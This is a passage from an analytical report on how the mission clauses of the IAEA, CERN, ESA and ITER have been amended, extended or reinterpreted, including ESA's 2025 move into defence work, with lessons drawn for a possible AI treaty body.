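The first estimate is probably too optimistic because it is based on a burst of acceptances that ended long ago. All three estimates also use a fixed threshold of 122. The threshold rises by two for every three new members, but it cannot go much beyond 130 because nearly every state has already joined.

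Even then, the board would not expand until it had adopted a list assigning every member to one of eight regions and the General Conference had confirmed it. Each vote requires 90% of those present and voting. If everyone voted, four governments could block the list on the present board, and 19 could block it in the conference. The allocation of seats would therefore be better protected than the agency's purpose, which two thirds of the members can change. Japan's original proposal was looser, and would have left the method of drawing up the list to a statement by the conference's president, according to the IAEA's report on the negotiations.

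### Why most members have not accepted

The fate of the budget amendment suggests that the larger board's 70 acceptances out of 182 don't mean most governments oppose it. The budget amendment, which the General Conference approved on the same day in 1999, would simply let the agency adopt a budget every two years instead of every year. A decision of the IAEA's General Conference describes two-year budgets as the "virtually universal practice" in the United Nations system, and every year from 2005 to 2024 the conference called on members to accept the change. The agency has also pointed out that yearly budgeting takes up a lot of staff time, both its own and its members'. Yet by June 2025 the budget amendment had only 62 acceptances, six fewer than the disputed one about seats, and had gained none in the previous year, according to IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025).

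The acceptance dates also suggest that governments treat both amendments as paperwork. Fifty-six states had accepted both by June 2025, and 51 of them accepted one on the same day as the other. Belgium accepted both on 28 January 2022, more than 22 years after the conference approved the texts. Probably no minister saw a reason to put the amendments before parliament, because Belgium would gain little from them and nobody would punish it for waiting. Opposition to two-year budgets seems an unlikely explanation for the delay.

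There is some evidence of real opposition too. Australia, Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Seychelles and Syria had accepted the budget amendment but not the one on the board. Since they had already approved one text, leaving out the other seems more likely to be deliberate. Iran and Syria may object to the regional list, which would have to place Israel in a region. The United States, Russia, China and India have accepted neither amendment. All four can expect seats on the board at its present size, and adding eight seats would reduce each one's share of the votes from 1 in 35 to 1 in 43. Large contributors may also prefer yearly budgets because they can bargain over them every year.

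No single explanation covers all of these governments, of which there are more than a hundred, but inaction probably accounts for most of them. Indifference blocks an amendment about as well as opposition does, which is reassuring for anyone who wants a mission clause to stay as it is, but less so for anyone who expects to find mistakes in the treaty later. If a clause turned out to leave a dangerous kind of AI system uncovered, it could stay in place for decades even if no member wanted to keep it.

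### The arithmetic of unanimity

Unanimity quickly becomes harder to reach as an organisation grows. Suppose each member accepts an amendment with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members accept is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.95, that chance is about 0.70 for ITER's seven members but only about 0.31 for ESA's 23.

| Chance that each member accepts | ITER, 7 of 7 | ESA, 23 of 23 | CERN, 25 of 25 | IAEA, 122 of 182 |
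|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.78 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.28 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

Under the IAEA's two-thirds rule, a popular amendment will almost certainly pass and an unpopular one will almost certainly fail. If each government independently had an even chance of accepting, this rule would stop an amendment more reliably than unanimity among seven governments, who would all accept 1 time in 128. Unanimity matters most between these extremes, when a clear majority wants to change the mission and a few governments object.

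These figures are not forecasts, because governments do not decide independently. Most members of CERN and ESA also belong to the European Union and regularly consult one another, and a council is unlikely to recommend an amendment that a member has already promised to reject. If governments tend to accept or refuse together, the chance that all 23 ESA members accept is higher than 0.31, and it rises to 0.95 if they always make the same choice.

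Bargaining has the opposite effect, because under unanimity each government knows that its refusal alone would block the amendment. Even a government that likes the amendment may therefore hold out for lower dues or a contract for its industry. At the IAEA, a single holdout gets nothing because the others can adopt the amendment without it.

The model also treats acceptance as a single event, but governments have years to decide and may never do so. All of CERN's members accepted its amendment in about three years, while 38% of the IAEA's members have accepted its amendment in more than 26. CERN needed acceptance from a higher proportion of its members, but it had far fewer members, and many wanted the accelerator that depended on the amendment. ITER's seven founders all ratified its agreement within a year of signing. A group of leading AI powers about as small as ITER's could amend a treaty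 quickly if they all wanted to, so requiring unanimity would protect the mission only as long as at least one of them still cared about it.

### ITER's end date

The treaties behind CERN, ESA and the IAEA have no fixed term, so their text stays in force if members do nothing. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* runs for 35 years from October 2007, and the project would then end unless the council had voted unanimously to extend the agreement.

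The last five years of the term are for shutting down the reactor and making it safe to hand over to France, which will dismantle it, so shutdown should begin in October 2037. But under the schedule ITER presented in 2024, it will be 2039 before the reactor starts running on deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen it needs to produce fusion power on a large scale. Earlier experiments with other gases can test the machine, but they cannot achieve the "sustained fusion power generation" that Article 2 calls an essential feature of the project. On the present dates, ITER would have to start closing down more than a year before it could carry out its mission.

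Article 24 allows the council to extend the agreement by at most ten years in total. The table assumes that a full extension would also delay the five-year shutdown by ten years.

| | No extension | Full ten-year extension |
|---|---|---|
| Council sets up a committee to study an extension | By October 2034 | By October 2034 |
| Council decides | By October 2036 | By October 2036 |
| Shutdown begins | October 2037 | October 2047 |
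| Agreement expires | October 2042 | October 2052 |
| Time for deuterium-tritium operation, starting in 2039 | None | About eight years |

France could agree to a shorter shutdown, which might allow a brief run before 2042 but hardly a proper research programme. The original schedule would have left about twenty years for experiments. Even with the full extension, the members would now get less than half that.

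The council's deadline for agreeing an extension also falls more than two years before the first deuterium-tritium experiments, so the members will have to commit more money without knowing whether the reactor works as intended. The committee must report on the state of the facilities, the budget for further operation and the effect on decommissioning costs. Any one member can then refuse. If each of the seven independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of an extension would be 70%. The true figure is probably higher, since all seven will have spent a great deal on the reactor by then. But a member that had lost interest in ITER could demand major concessions for its vote, or wait for the deadline to pass.

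The council cannot settle such a dispute by extending the agreement on new terms, because an extension may not change the nature of ITER's activities or the framework for the members' contributions. A member that wanted to pay on different terms would need a formal amendment, which all seven governments would have to ratify.

If deuterium-tritium operation slipped by about another eight years, to the late 2040s, even the full ten-year extension would leave no time for it before shutdown. The members would then have to amend Article 24 or sign a new agreement.

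## Who decides what the mission words mean, and who can object

A council can do something new without amending the mission clause if it can read the existing words as allowing it. A new reading does not have to go to national parliaments, and sometimes the members never vote on it. How far a council can go depends on the rules for interpreting treaties and on whether anyone can get a court to apply them.

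### How lawyers read a founding treaty

The main rules for interpreting treaties are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 5 applies them to treaties that create international organisations, "without prejudice to any relevant rules of the organization", so a charter can have its own rules. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) that the rules on interpretation are also customary law, so they cover treaties older than the Convention, such as the charters of CERN and the IAEA.

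Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice that shows they agree on a reading. Article 32 allows other evidence, such as the drafting history, to confirm the meaning, or to settle it if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

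Members can affect the meaning of a clause by the way they apply it, so later practice matters a great deal for durability. The International Law Commission concluded that practice can narrow or widen the possible readings, and that it carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. Not every government has to take part in the practice, and silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. A government that dislikes a new programme should therefore object on the record. The conduct of scientists, staff and campaigners does not count as practice under these rules, though it may help a court to assess what the governments did.

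In principle, there is a limit to how far parties can reinterpret a treaty. The commission presumes that parties who apply a treaty in a new way mean to interpret it, not amend it, and it found no general recognition that practice alone can amend a treaty. But unless a case reaches a court, the members themselves decide where a broad interpretation becomes an amendment.

Practice can also help show whether the founders expected a word's meaning to change. "Peaceful" may be such a word, and ESA's members have relied on a broad reading of it to take on defence work. "Safe" would probably be another. An AI treaty that used the word without defining it would leave most of its meaning to the states that applied it.

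### Powers that the charter does not mention

No founding treaty lists everything an organisation will need to do. International courts have therefore accepted that organisations have implied powers, which the treaty does not state but the organisation needs to do its job. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held that the UN has powers "essential to the performance of its duties" even if its Charter does not mention them.

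CERN's convention explicitly gives the council "such other powers" as may be necessary for the convention's purposes, and ITER's agreement has a similar clause. CERN now has associate members, for example, although the convention has no article on them.

Because the test depends on the organisation's purpose, a broad mission brings broad implied powers. An AI body with a duty to "make AI safe" could claim the power to do almost anything connected with AI. If its treaty only required it to inspect training runs above a stated size, it could presumably claim the power to hire inspectors and buy equipment, but not much else.

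### Who judges first: the United Nations' expenses

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of two peacekeeping operations, one in the Congo and one in the Middle East, counted as "expenses of the Organization", which the UN Charter requires members to share. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court found that they did, by nine votes to five according to its summary.

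The judges tested the spending against the purposes in the Charter. Money spent on anything else would not be an expense of the UN, whose purposes they described as very broad but limited. But if the UN could reasonably claim that an action served one of its stated purposes, they would presume that the action was within its powers. Even if the wrong part of the UN had ordered the action, the UN might still have to pay, much as a company can be bound by an agent who exceeded his authority.

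National legal systems often have a procedure for striking down an invalid law or government decision. The International Court of Justice found no such procedure in the UN. Governments had rejected proposals in 1945 to give the court the final word on the UN Charter's meaning, so, the court said, "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction".

This gives a considerable advantage to a council that wants to stretch its mission. The council judges its own powers first, and anyone who disagrees has to find a court that can hear the case and then overcome a presumption that the council was right. The opinion concerned the UN, whose purposes include international peace and security, and a court might apply a weaker presumption to a laboratory or an inspectorate with a narrower charter. The opinion was also only advisory, and the Soviet Union and France went on withholding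 money for the Congo operation.

### A mission clause that did limit an organisation

The World Health Organization (WHO) tested the limits of its mission clause in 1993, when its assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given their effects on health and the environment. Thirty-five governments sent written statements, and some of them argued that the question fell outside the WHO's mission. On 8 July 1996 the court agreed with them and voted eleven to three not to answer, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996).

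The WHO's constitution seemed to give it a broad mandate. Its objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and the last of its 22 listed functions is to take "all necessary action" to attain that objective. In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for their use. But they reasoned that a bomb has the same effects on health whether or not its use is lawful, so the WHO did not need to know about legality to do its work.

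The judges relied on the principle of speciality. A state can act on any subject, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it to promote particular common interests. The judges refused to imply a power to examine the legality of weapons, partly because questions of force and disarmament belong to the UN itself. The WHO's past practice did not support such a power either, since its earlier reports and resolutions had dealt with health effects. The assembly's request could not create a new practice on its own, especially as some members had opposed it.

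The assembly had followed its voting rules, but the judges held that a majority vote could not give the assembly a power it lacked. This part of the opinion matters most for a mission clause, because it means that if a council approves something the charter forbids, the approval may be void however many members voted for it.

The opinion had a narrower effect than this principle suggests. The court applied the limits in the WHO's constitution because the WHO had asked it for an opinion, and it had to check that the question fell within the WHO's activities before it could answer. If the WHO had instead published a report calling nuclear weapons illegal, nobody would have had an obvious way to stop it. The case also took nearly three years from filing, long enough for a company to release several generations of AI models. The UN expenses case took seven months.

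### Where a member can take a dispute

An outvoted member needs somewhere to take its objection, and the four treaties differ a good deal on this.

| | Who can bring a dispute | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One member against another | The council tries to settle it | International Court of Justice, unless the members in dispute choose another method |
| ESA | A member against another member or against ESA | The council tries to settle it | Binding arbitration, if either side asks for it |
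| IAEA | In practice, one member against another | Negotiation | International Court of Justice, unless the parties choose another method |
| ITER | A member against another member or against ITER | Consultation, then mediation | Only what both sides agree to, such as arbitration |

CERN's clause protects its mission more than the voting rules alone suggest. Suppose 17 of the 25 members approved a programme that served one country's armed forces. Any of the other eight could first ask the council to settle the matter and then take it to the International Court of Justice, where the opinion in the WHO case would help its argument. Only states can be parties to cases there, so the objector would have to sue the members that voted for the programme rather than CERN. At ESA, an objecting member could bring a claim against the agency directly.

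The IAEA's statute also allows its General Conference or its Board of Governors to ask the court for an advisory opinion, if the UN General Assembly has authorised it to do so and the question falls within the agency's activities. But a majority has to vote for the request, so this is of little use to a minority that thinks the majority has gone too far.

ITER's dispute process is quick but weak. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, the council chair normally mediates. If the chair's own government is involved in the dispute, a representative of a neutral member mediates instead. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days of a request and finish within another 60, and then issues a report with a recommendation that neither side has to follow.

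ITER's council voting rules partly make up for this. The council must set its policy on peaceful uses and non-proliferation unanimously, so any member can block a looser policy before it takes effect. This veto would not help much if another member quietly used ITER technology for weapons, since the objector could again turn only to mediation.

No court or tribunal is known to have ruled on what the four mission clauses mean, so the councils' own interpretations have stood. The lack of rulings does not prove that the organisations have always kept to their missions. Governments are reluctant to sue partners they have to work with, and members have easier ways to object, such as paying late, staying out of a programme or threatening to leave. A departure from the mission may also harm no particular member.

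### Why outsiders usually cannot sue

People outside the council have even fewer options. International organisations are usually immune from national courts, so a judge cannot hear a case against them unless they waive that immunity. Without immunity, the host country's courts could give it much more influence over the organisation than other members have. The IAEA's statute grants the agency the immunities it needs to carry out its functions in every member's territory. CERN's convention left the details to agreements with its member states, and CERN has had a separate protocol on privileges and immunities since 2004.

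An organisation can waive its immunity, but its own members may control that decision. At ITER, the council must decide unanimously that a waiver would not be contrary to the interests of the organisation and its members. A single government could therefore stop a citizen from arguing in court that ITER had broken its duty to use technology peacefully, even if that government's own conduct was in question.

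Even if immunity did not prevent a court from hearing the case, a private person would usually have no right under the treaty to enforce, because a founding treaty mostly creates rights and duties between states. Staff can take complaints about their employment to special tribunals, such as the one run by the International Labour Organization. An engineer dismissed for refusing to do military work might get a hearing there, but the case would be about the dismissal, and one who disagreed with the programme but kept the job would have no case.

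The most practical course for outsiders is to persuade a government to object for them. Austrian scientists did something similar in 2009, when their petition helped keep the country in CERN. This works only if a member government will take up the issue, and the companies and armed forces on the other side can lobby that government too.

Outsiders have a better chance of objecting successfully where a treaty leaves a subject to national law. ITER's immunities do not reduce its duty to obey French safety law, so a national regulator has authority over the project that does not depend on the council. No regulator has similar authority over the peaceful-use clause. A similar arrangement might protect safety at an AI laboratory created by treaty better than any wording in the mission clause, provided the host country had a competent regulator and wanted to use it.

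### How "European States" came to include the rest of the world

CERN's council changed its reading of Article II in 2010. The article provides for collaboration "among European States", but nothing in the convention limits membership to them. Article III allows the council to admit "other States" by a unanimous vote and does not specify where they must be. According to CERN Courier (2014), the provisional council of the early 1950s argued about members from outside Europe, could not agree, and deliberately settled on wording that left the choice open.

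For more than fifty years, CERN's council repeatedly read the convention as restricting membership to European states, according to Voss (2014), a set of slides on CERN's enlargement. The council looked for other ways to work with countries that wanted to help with the Large Hadron Collider. According to a CERN paper, a committee of the council decided in 1995 against creating an associate status for non-European states, because agreements with individual countries such as the United States and Japan seemed more suitable. The council nevertheless created the status in 2002.

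The CERN Council's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010) records a unanimous decision in June 2010 to open membership to all states "irrespective of their geographical location". The council also replaced the 2002 status with a new associate membership, open to any country. A working group had begun preparing the change in December 2008, about eighteen months earlier. Unlike the 1971 amendment, the new reading did not need written acceptance from every member.

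Lawyers could have argued either way about whether CERN's convention limited membership to European states. The organisation's name, the phrase in Article II and half a century of consistent practice all supported a limit. The open wording of Article III and the drafting history, which Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows readers to consult when a text is ambiguous, supported the opposite reading. The council had read the convention as restricting membership for most of CERN's existence, but the CERN Bulletin's *Broader horizons ahead* (2010) stated that it "does not include a provision restricting CERN Membership to European States".

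The unanimous vote probably settled the matter, because Article 31 counts a later agreement between the parties when interpreting a treaty. CERN had 20 members at the time, and several other items at the same session passed by 19 votes to none, so one government may have been absent or chosen not to vote. Its silence could still count as acceptance.

CERN does not seem to have lost its mission by opening membership to countries outside Europe. It went on doing the same research, and its council promised that European members would stay in the majority. A country must spend at least two years as an associate before it can become a full member, and every existing member must agree to admit it. By November 2014, ten countries had applied for full or associate membership, including Brazil and Pakistan, and Israel had become the 21st member. Someone who valued CERN as a project for European unity,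 which was one of its founders' aims, might still regret the change.

The council's members kept the old reading while it suited them and dropped it when they needed more partners. Countries outside Europe had provided only about 10% of the Large Hadron Collider's accelerator, mostly as equipment, and CERN Courier called it "inconceivable" that CERN could build its next big machine with the same membership and funding. The number of scientists and engineers using the laboratory had also grown from just over 6,000 in 2004 to almost 11,000, mainly because of non-member countries.

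### Why the ban on military work has held

The other half of Article II, which says CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", has never been tested so directly. No member is known to have asked CERN's council to approve work for its armed forces, and the council has not adopted a looser reading of the wording. The members also left it unchanged when they amended the convention in 1971.

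The war in Ukraine was at most an indirect test of CERN's ban on military work. When the council announced in June 2022 that it intended to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus, it recalled that CERN was founded to bring nations together "for the peaceful pursuit of science" (CERN Council, 2022). But the ban covers CERN's own work, not the conduct of its partners' governments, so Russian physicists could have gone on studying particles in Geneva without breaking it.

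CERN's ban on military work has lasted partly because of its wording. The military sentence is a prohibition, whereas "European States" only describes who collaborates, and "no concern with" is broad enough to cover sponsorship and advice as well as experiments. The article also requires CERN to "confine its activities" to a list covering laboratories for high-energy particle research and cooperation in related science. The council could not easily claim an implied power to go beyond that list, because an organisation may use its powers fully only where its charter does not restrict them.

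The sentence still leaves some room for argument. Suppose a defence ministry offered to pay for a new radiation detector. If the ministry wrote the specifications to suit its own equipment, CERN would be working to a military requirement, and a member that objected would have a strong case. If CERN's physicists wanted the detector anyway and published the design, the council could reasonably call it pure research, even if the ministry later copied it, because the sentence restricts what CERN works for, not who may use the results.

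The duty to publish makes this gap less attractive, because an army that paid for research at CERN would have to share the results with every other army. The convention also lets members withhold information if sharing it would harm their security, so a state with a weapons programme can take part in CERN without exposing its secrets. Military work is therefore easier to do at home, where CERN's members have always been able to do it. Britain, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, nine months before the convention was ready to sign.

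This lack of demand probably did more than the wording to preserve the ban. Once the members had a reason to, they reinterpreted "European States" despite fifty years of consistent practice, but they have had no comparable reason to reinterpret the sentence on military work. The wording would still make an attempt conspicuous and give an outvoted member specific text to cite in court.

An AI laboratory could copy CERN's ban on military work more easily than its duty to publish, because publishing the details of a powerful model could let anyone build or misuse it. An inspectorate would have a similar problem, since companies would expect it to protect their secrets, as the IAEA's statute requires its staff to do. If either body kept most of its work confidential, outsiders would find it much harder to notice that its council had begun to reinterpret the mission.

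## How the European Space Agency took on defence work without amending its charter

In November 2025 ESA's members agreed to pay for a programme aimed partly at defence users. Article II of their convention still limited the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes", as it had since 1975. The members interpreted "peaceful" broadly, an approach that needed far fewer votes than amending the convention.

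### An inherited phrase

ESA's founders took the peaceful-purposes wording from the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), one of the two bodies that ESA replaced. The UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Space Research Organisation* (1964) reprints the text that governments signed on 14 June 1962, which provides for collaboration "exclusively for peaceful purposes" in both the preamble and Article II. The 1975 ESA convention, in the United Nations Treaty Series, uses almost the same words three times, twice in the preamble and once in Article II.

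ESRO could easily keep to this because it did scientific research. It launched satellites, space probes and sounding rockets, which carry instruments briefly into space. It had to make its scientific results public, and normally its technical results too, so an army could learn little from ESRO that other countries could not also learn.

The 1975 convention added "space applications" to the agency's work. In practice, these are satellites for navigation, communications and observing the Earth, all of which armed forces want. ESA must still publish scientific results, but it discloses its technical data to member states, which may use it "for their own purposes". After 1975, therefore, the word "peaceful" was almost the only barrier to military work at the agency.

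### Non-military or non-aggressive

In *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?*, Sarah Madden, a space lawyer in London, explained to Parsonson that "peaceful" can be read narrowly to mean non-military, or broadly to mean non-aggressive, which allows defensive military work.

If a defence ministry asked ESA for a reconnaissance satellite, ESA would have to refuse under the non-military reading, although the ministry could still use pictures from a civilian satellite. Under the non-aggressive reading, ESA could build the reconnaissance satellite, provided the ministry wanted it for defence.

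Other treaties partly support each side. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes only and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has similar rules for the Moon and other celestial bodies, but in Earth orbit it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Several countries have flown military reconnaissance satellites for decades, and governments generally treat them as lawful.

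### Two decades of mixed signals

In the early 2000s ESA was responsible only for civilian spaceflight, but governments were increasingly justifying space projects that had military uses by calling them "security-related", according to FlightGlobal. One of these projects was an environmental monitoring system that later became Copernicus. Roger Bonnet, a former ESA science director, called it "effectively equivalent to a military system".

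Copernicus and the satellite navigation system Galileo are European Union programmes, and ESA develops much of their technology. Both mainly serve civilians, but armed forces can also use their images and positioning signals. ESA could work on them without deciding what "peaceful" meant in its charter, because their civilian uses were enough to justify them.

Around 2005 SpaceNews reported that people had recently begun to interpret the clause in ESA's charter as "non-aggressive". An ESA official named Del Monte ruled out "ESA-designed military satellites" but said the agency was "looking for a niche". It had opened talks with the European Defence Agency, the EU body for military cooperation. Soon afterwards, according to FlightGlobal, ESA's director general, Jean-Jacques Dordain, predicted that the agency would one day provide space capabilities for its members' armed forces as well as for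 scientists and civilians. In May 2007 ministers from ESA and the EU adopted a joint space policy. ESA's *Europe's Space Policy becomes a reality today (4th Space Council)* (2007) described the policy's wider scope as including "security and defence space programmes".

But more than ten years later ESA's next director general, Johann-Dietrich Wörner, was still ruling out military projects. Around the end of 2019 he told a conference in Helsinki that he would normally agree that defence is peaceful. But ESA's members had "a rather radical interpretation" of the term, "and therefore we are not working on any military project at all", the Jersey Evening Post reported. In January 2020 he told Innovation News Network that some people at ESA thought its contacts with the European Defence Agency already went too far, while others wanted more. The two agencies had no concrete joint projects. Wörner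 was somewhat more open to observation and surveillance from space, but he would not support its "militarisation".

ESA's lawyers avoided the question in these years. Ferrazzani (2016), in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution*, and ESA's *The European Space Agency as a mechanism and an actor* (2018) both advise interpreting the clause in light of the United Nations Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and customary law, but neither says whether that reading allows defence work.

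The EU may have done more than ESA's own members to move the agency towards security work. Nina Klimburg-Witjes, a scholar at the University of Vienna, writes that EU institutions came to present space as support for their security policies, including military missions abroad, "without much public debate", and that ESA followed. Finabel (2024), an organisation of European armies, also suggests that the EU pushed ESA to change, and describes the change as a reinterpretation of ESA's founding mission. The EU is not a party to the ESA Convention and has no vote on ESA's council, but it pays ESA to develop large programmes, and most ESA members are also EU members.

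### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments wanted more military capability of their own. A European space official quoted in Breaking Defense's *In historic shift, ESA poised to take on defense role* also mentioned new American policies. Wörner's successor, Josef Aschbacher, told the news site Euractiv that ESA's members had discussed the peaceful-purposes clause "at length" in 2024 (Posaner, 2025, *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*).

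Aschbacher announced the resulting programme, European Resilience from Space, on 14 May 2025. *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* (Aschbacher, 2025) describes its three parts as Earth observation, secure communications, and navigation that works despite jamming. The observation part prepares for a future EU satellite service that would give governments and armed forces very detailed images less than 30 minutes apart. The EU will own that system and set its requirements, while ESA helps to design and develop it.

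The programme is optional, so it needed approval in two stages. First the council had to pass an enabling resolution by a majority of all members (12 of 23). According to ESA's 2018 paper, the council checks at this stage whether a programme's scope and objectives comply with the convention. The states that want to take part then settle the details in a separate international agreement, which the council merely notes.

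The council passed the enabling resolution at its meeting on 11 and 12 June 2025, where the EU's commissioner for defence and space also spoke. ESA (2025) said the programme was for "resilience and security purposes". The resolution was the council's formal opportunity to decide whether the programme was peaceful, and it could have passed with 11 members voting against it.

Ministers met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November to pledge money. ESA (2025) announced a "clear mandate" to use space applications for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it "an historic change". Aschbacher had asked for roughly €1 billion for this work. Members pledged €1.35 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025). That was about 6% of the €22.3 billion ESA raised in total. Parsonson found that one element of the observation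 work received €166.63 million against a request for €100 million. The ministers left subscriptions open into 2026 so governments could add more.

No government had to contribute to the programme, and the programme did not need the unanimous vote that sets the budget for mandatory activities. ESA's announcement does not report a vote on the defence mandate itself. Where the convention sets no other rule, the council decides by a simple majority of the members present and voting.

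On 30 January 2026 ESA announced that Laurent Jaffart would lead a new Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity Directorate, which would work in line with the "security and defence priorities" of the members, the EU and European defence agencies. Under the convention, the council appoints senior managers by a two-thirds majority of all members. In September ESA hired two companies, ICEYE and Leonardo, to study designs for the EU's observation service, with European Commission funding. By then ESA (2026) was openly calling the observation part a "dual-use programme", meaning it has both civilian and military uses. ESA hopes to launch the first satellite by the end of 2028, according to Space4Peace's *ESA advances ERS program, marking shift toward dual-use and defense*.

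An interim ministerial meeting in Rome on 15 December 2026 is due to discuss exploration, including Europe's presence in orbit after the International Space Station and its plans for the Moon, according to ESA's *Invito Stampa* (2026). Defence is not on the agenda, and ESA (2026) expects any early work to fit within existing budgets.

| Step | Approval required | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling resolution, June 2025 | Majority of all members, 12 of 23 | None at this stage |
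| Subscriptions, November 2025 | Each government decides for itself | €1.35 billion |
| Head of the new directorate, January 2026 | Two thirds of all members, 16 of 23 | No pledges involved |
| Interim ministerial meeting, 15 December 2026 | Not yet held | Existing budgets |
| For comparison, amending Article II | Acceptance by all 23 | None |

### Did ESA need an amendment?

In a statement to Parsonson, ESA argued that the clause takes its meaning from international law, particularly the United Nations Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. It said these prohibit aggression but not technology with both civilian and military uses, so Article II does not stop ESA from developing "essential security and defence technologies" for its members. ESA added that it and its members had "consistently" interpreted the clause this way.

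Aschbacher relied more on what the members wanted. He told Posaner in October 2025 that the programme "does not need a change in our convention" because "the wording 'peaceful purposes' is really interpreted for defence". He said the best proof that governments accepted this "is that they asked me to table a programme".

The members' agreement is the strongest part of ESA's case, because a later agreement between the parties helps determine what a treaty means. Aschbacher said all 23 countries had agreed to include defence projects, and no member is known to have formally objected. If even one had, ESA's case would have been much weaker, because a majority cannot agree to an interpretation on behalf of all the parties.

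The wording also helps ESA more than its critics tend to admit. In 1962 European governments could have modelled a ban on military work on CERN's 1953 convention. They had even opened the agreement that set up ESRO's preparatory commission for signature at Meyrin, the Swiss commune where CERN has its main site. Yet they wrote "peaceful purposes" instead of copying CERN's phrase about "military requirements". They may have wanted to leave room for defence, or they may have thought "exclusively" had settled the matter. Neither convention gives their reasons.

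Critics can reply that ESA's interpretation makes the clause almost redundant. The United Nations Charter already forbids its members to commit aggression, so the founders had little need to say three times that they would not commit it through a space agency. They also applied "exclusively peaceful" to all of ESA's work, including satellites in Earth orbit, whereas the Outer Space Treaty applies that phrase only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. If the founders had only wanted to follow the Outer Space Treaty, they could have referred to it, since it was eight years old by then.

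The history of the phrase supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. ESRO was a research body, and ESA described itself as civilian for most of its first fifty years. Defence24's *ESA launches into European defence* concludes that the agency "was never meant to contribute to European defence". The founders may well have expected that, but drafting history is only secondary evidence of a treaty's meaning and would not easily outweigh a recent agreement among all the members.

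ESA's claim that it has interpreted the clause consistently is the weakest part of its argument. Madden agrees with ESA that the broad reading goes back at least twenty years, and the SpaceNews report from around 2005 supports her. But Wörner said publicly that the members' interpretation ruled out military projects. ESA could answer that the legal meaning stayed the same and only the members' willingness to do defence work changed, though Wörner attributed the ban to how they interpreted the clause. It is also hard to see why the November 2025 mandate was "historic" if the members had always read the clause broadly.

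ESA was probably entitled to take on defence work without an amendment because its members agreed in 2024 and 2025 on a new interpretation of the peaceful-purposes clause, not because they had always read it that way. This matters for durability because, if members can loosen the clause by agreement now, they can loosen it further later.

### What the clause still forbids

ESA interprets Article II as prohibiting "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace", so it could not lawfully develop a system to help a member state invade another country. The council must also bear the agency's peaceful purposes in mind when it sets rules, by a two-thirds majority, for exporting ESA technology outside the member states.

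The clause seems to clearly rule out little else. If military work is acceptable whenever it is defensive, ESA could perhaps develop a weapon to protect European satellites from attack. European Resilience from Space includes no weapons, and Aschbacher has said that ESA does not intend to operate military satellites and that key security capabilities should stay under national control. But these are policies, which the members could change without amending Article II.

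The non-aggressive test is also much harder to apply than the non-military one. The council can ask who a satellite is for before approving it, and this programme would have had trouble passing a non-military test. Aschbacher told Posaner that it was "really dedicated to a new group of users", namely security and defence users. Whether a satellite serves aggression, however, depends on what a government does with its pictures years later. An image of an airfield could help a country prepare its defences or choose targets for a first strike, and ESA's engineers could not tell which when they built the camera. An AI developer that promised only "non-aggressive" uses of a general-purpose model would have the same difficulty predicting how it would be used.

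### What the members avoided by not amending

An amendment would have needed all 23 members, including the neutral states of Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, to approve defence work explicitly.

Because the programme was optional, a government with doubts could stay out and avoid a debate at home, which probably made objections less likely. But a government that stayed out would have no vote on how the programme runs, so those with the strongest doubts may have little say in how far the defence work goes.

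If each of the 23 governments independently had a 60% chance of supporting defence work, an enabling resolution would pass about 84% of the time, while an amendment would pass about once in 127,000 attempts. Governments do not decide independently, so the actual gap in odds is smaller.

Reinterpreting the charter was also quick. Aschbacher presented the programme in May 2025 and had the money by the end of November, a little over six months later, although the members had been discussing the clause since 2024. By comparison, CERN's 1971 amendment took about three years.

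Defence work may have held back funding for ESA's other programmes. ESA asked for €3.7 billion for human and robotic exploration at Bremen and received just over €2.9 billion, while governments gave its defence-related programme more than it had requested. Parsonson worries that exploration, which is optional and has few military uses, will keep losing out. The evidence for this is thin so far. Exploration still received about €200 million more than in the previous three years, without adjusting for inflation, and nobody has shown that governments moved money from one programme to the other. The mandatory science programme's budget will rise by 3.5% a year above inflation.

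A member that thinks ESA has exceeded its charter can still demand binding arbitration. Each side would name one arbitrator, those two would choose a third, and neither side could appeal. No government is known to have demanded arbitration, and one that did would have to explain why it had let the programme go ahead in 2025.

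## How the IAEA's inspection role grew, and what it could enforce

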